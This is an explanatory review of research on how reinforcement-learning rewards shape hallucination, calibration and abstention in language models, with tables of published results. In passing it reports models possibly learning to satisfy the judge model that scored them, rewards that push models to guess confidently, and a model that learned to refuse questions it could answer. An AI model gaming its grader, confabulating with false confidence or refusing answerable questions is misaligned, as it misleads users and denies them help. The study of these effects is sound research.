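The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is 2pq − q², which is highest when q equals p. The table shows this for a model that is right 70% of the time.

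| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |

A scoring rule that rewards honest confidence in this way is called proper. When a model reports its confidence honestly, its expected score is p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Not every proper rule also rewards choosing that answer. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared one, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with honest confidence, has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0.

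Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same formula from OpenAI's open rubric, which sets a confidence target t. They rescale the scores to between −1 and 1, assume that software withholds any answer whose stated confidence is below t, and average the scores over all values of t from 0 to 1. They first tried putting a random target in each prompt, but the model hardly adjusted to it and abstained too often, even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

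### Scoring abstention separately

Wei and colleagues trained two models on questions from CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, and tested them on CRAG and three other benchmarks. The table shows the models' average results when they answered from memory. Figures marked ≈ are calculated from published figures.

| Model and reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
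| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | ≈15% | ≈62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, binary | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | ≈63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ternary | 31.0% | 20.5% | ≈49% | ≈40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | ≈16% | ≈73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, binary | 28.6% | 70.6% | ≈1% | ≈71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ternary | 18.6% | 12.9% | ≈69% | ≈41% |

The two Llama versions had the same pretraining, size and training questions, yet one gave three times as many wrong answers as the other. This is strong evidence that rewards affect confabulation. But neither model recalled more under the ternary reward than before training, so the whole improvement came from abstaining. The models did abstain selectively, because they were wrong in a smaller share of their attempts than the roughly 62% or 73% expected if they had abstained at random.

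When the models also received retrieved documents, the ternary reward raised Llama's accuracy from 37.7% to 44.4% and cut its errors from 54.1% to 18.8%. The binary reward raised accuracy further, to 52.2%, so learning to abstain still meant giving fewer correct answers. *KARL* (2026) describes this loss of accuracy as a general weakness of methods that reward abstention.

It is less clear how much the exact value of the abstention reward matters. On CRAG with documents, Wei and colleagues raised this reward from −0.5 to 0 and then to 0.5. Llama's abstentions rose from 15.4% to 24.0% and then 33.7%, while its errors fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that this value directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and errors.

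However, in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried the same three values on nine combinations of model and test. In eight of them, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points. They cite *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), which attributes this narrow range to a vanishing training signal. For example, if every sampled reply to a question is an abstention, all the replies get the same score, so none beats the average and there is no training signal, whatever the reward for abstaining.

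### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would sometimes lack the information it needed. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The other six tests cover factual recall, science, mathematics and common sense.

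| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence reward hardly changed the number of wrong HotpotQA answers, but the model stated lower confidence in them. By the usual definition, a false answer given with a stated confidence of 20% is a mistake but hardly a confabulation. A developer could also withhold low-confidence answers, though this would lose the few that are right.

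Much of the improvement came from the reward rather than the prompt. Asking the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its HotpotQA calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence reward reached 0.09 even without that analysis. A successor, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps the formula but also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

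### Better answers or fewer answers

A model can make fewer errors by answering better or by declining the right questions. Zhang and colleagues separate the two effects with an exact formula for the error rate among attempted answers:

error rate = r₀/c − A − D × (1 − c)/c

Here r₀ is the share of questions the model got wrong before it could abstain, and c is the share it now answers. A is the net number of answers that changed from wrong to right, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of abstentions that replaced a wrong answer.

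Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions wrong. It then learns to abstain on 500 questions, including 420 it would have got wrong. That leaves 80 errors in 500 answers, or 16%. If it also turns a net 25 wrong answers into right ones, the error rate falls to 11%.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to models trained with TruthRL's ternary reward. For comparison, they took the same models before that training and used software to withhold an answer when several sampled answers varied too much in meaning. Both methods answered the same share of questions. On average, 84.3% of the trained models' abstentions replaced wrong answers, compared with 84.6% for the software. The trained models still had a lower error rate, 26.9% compared with 31.3%, because their answers had improved.

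The team then trained models for accuracy alone and used a classifier that reads the model's internal state to withhold uncertain answers after training. Across the three abstention rewards, the average error rate was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, although TruthRL did better in 10 of 27 comparisons. A developer can therefore reward guessing during training and still get few false statements if something outside the model filters its answers.

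In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) tested whether abstention training adds knowledge. In 814 training runs, they taught models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer short questions or say "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.5. They then blocked the words "I don't know", so the trained models had to give their best answer to every new question. When the grader knew the answers, accuracy was within half a point of the untrained model's, excluding runs in which the model had learned to abstain almost always.

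Yue and Vance estimate that the grader's knowledge corrected only about one new answer in a hundred. The trained models were no better at choosing which questions to answer than the untrained model was when it sampled 32 answers and abstained if too few agreed. Training let the model make a similar choice in one attempt instead of 32, but the information about its uncertainty was already in the untrained model.

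They confirmed this with a grader that had no answer key. The grader rewarded a model for giving the answer that at least 20 of the model's 32 earlier samples agreed on, and for abstaining if there was no such answer. On new questions, models trained this way scored on average only 0.2 points lower than models trained with the correct answers, on a 100-point scale.

### Rewards that increase guessing

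Rewarding only correct answers can make models abstain less often. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on competition mathematics and then gave them questions with no answer. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable problems before training and 8% afterwards.

Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarding the model for declining them raised the figure to 85%. Accuracy on school mathematics was 85% with this mixture and 90% without it. On answerable problems, wrong answers and abstentions still both earned zero reward. The reward therefore trained the model to spot missing information but gave it no incentive to abstain when it didn't know an obscure fact.

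Preference training can have a similar effect. Developers train the model on pairs of responses to favour the one that raters preferred, which may be fluent but false. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, found that a standard version raised the hallucination rate in five of seven models. They then swapped the labels whenever the preferred response was false and the other was true, and gave extra weight to pairs in which only one response was true.

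With these changes, the rate fell below its starting value in six models, including from 42.4% to 8.4% in Qwen3-8B, but rose from 9.8% to 11.6% in Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so the models may partly have learned to satisfy that judge. The rates also do not show whether the models recalled more or made safer claims.

Released models provide weaker evidence, because developers change much more than the reward between versions. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, from April 2025, gives results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The older o1 had a hallucination rate of 16% and an accuracy of 47%, compared with 33% and 59% for o3, and 48% and 36% for o4-mini. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's result to its smaller size, which leaves it with less knowledge of the world.

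That explanation does not fit o3, which was more accurate than o1. If both rates cover all the questions, o1 gave neither a correct nor a false answer to 37% of them, compared with 8% for o3, so o3 would have guessed much more often. But Willison (2025), who reproduced the results, noted that OpenAI appeared to have shared no further details of the test.

### Longer reasoning

A model can also become more willing to guess without any new training. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 models on factual questions at different reasoning lengths, with no search tool. Longer reasoning rarely led to consistent gains in accuracy. On SimpleQA, it raised the share of false answers by 9 percentage points in GPT-5, more than 15 in GPT-5 mini and 25 in gpt-oss-20b.

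Nearly all of the change in false answers came from how often the models answered instead of abstaining. In gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined when it reasoned less. Grok-3 mini's false answers fell by 4.4 points, but 93% of the answers that were no longer false had become abstentions. Extra reasoning cannot supply a fact the model never stored, such as a birthday, but it can help with questions that require several steps. Gemini 2.5 improved on these when it had enough tokens to finish reasoning.

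Zhao and colleagues suggest that long reasoning causes a form of confirmation bias. In one example, gpt-oss-20b first wrote that a computer scientist had "maybe" received an honour in 2005, then invented supporting details, and finally described the wrong year as fairly certain. They also report that wrong answers first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% at high effort. The second result is weak evidence because the reasoning was more than eight times longer at high effort, so the wrong answers appeared after more text than at low effort.

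Later models show that reasoning models need not have a high rate of false statements. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* compares gpt-5-thinking with its predecessor, o3, on real ChatGPT requests with web browsing. It reports that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, compared with 12.7% of o3's. The number of correct claims per response fell only from 7.7 to 7.2, so most of the improvement did not come from saying less. In the SimpleQA comparison, by contrast, gpt-5-thinking-mini improved on o4-mini mainly by abstaining.

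### Whether abstention carries over to new topics

To be of much use, abstention training must work beyond the topics in the training questions, and the evidence that it does is mixed. After training on CRAG, Wei and colleagues' models also made fewer errors on the three other collections. On MuSiQue, the hardest, Llama's error rate fell from 64.7% to 16.0%. But it answered only 8.2% of questions correctly, so about two-thirds of its attempts were wrong, although the training reward makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being correct is above 50%.

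Training with rewards seems to carry over to other tasks better than fine-tuning on refusals. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama to reply "I don't know" to questions it had never answered correctly in 256 attempts. That model declined 91% of school mathematics problems, and its accuracy was 2.4%. The model trained with the ternary reward declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training.

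Wu and colleagues tested a bigger change of subject by training a 4-billion-parameter model with the confidence reward on mathematics alone, then giving it SimpleQA's factual questions. It answered about 6% of them correctly both before and after training. The published scores imply that, if software withheld every answer with a stated confidence below 50%, the training would reduce false answers from 80–86% of all questions to 40–46%. Some caution carried over from mathematics, but the model's stated confidence in its factual answers was still much too high. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) found that models trained to abstain on questions about time-sensitive facts generalised poorly to other domains.

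A model can also learn to abstain on a whole topic it knows well. In one of Yue and Vance's experiments, a strict judge model rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. Of the 187 capitals of former states that Llama had known, it then refused to name 98%, including Rome for the Roman Empire, yet it still named the capitals of present-day states. When Yue and Vance blocked "I don't know", Llama gave 94% of the refused capitals correctly. In a controlled version, they changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers, and refusals on unseen former states rose from 5% to 90%. The problem did not show up in overall accuracy or abstention rates.

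### Suppressing an error and causing it

Rewarding abstention can reduce confabulation even if earlier rewards did not cause it, so the success of abstention rewards does not establish where the errors came from. The experiments with correctness-only rewards are better evidence of cause, because those rewards made models guess more. In Wei and colleagues' test, the binary reward raised the share of all questions that Llama answered falsely from 53% to 63%. Its error rate on the questions it attempted stayed about the same, so the extra errors came from answering questions it would previously have declined.

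However, Llama was already wrong on more than half the questions before this training, and its developer's earlier post-training may or may not have contributed. Damani and colleagues' results suggest that the problem begins before reinforcement learning. Their base model had a calibration error of 0.53 on HotpotQA, and the correctness-only reward lowered it to 0.37. On the other six tests, the same reward raised the error, but only from 0.40 to 0.46.

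The reward changed whether Yue and Vance's models stated their guesses, but had little effect on how accurate those guesses were. When forced to answer the questions they had learned to refuse, the models were right about as often as before abstention training. Interference, limited storage or facts missing from the training text could each have produced the false answers.
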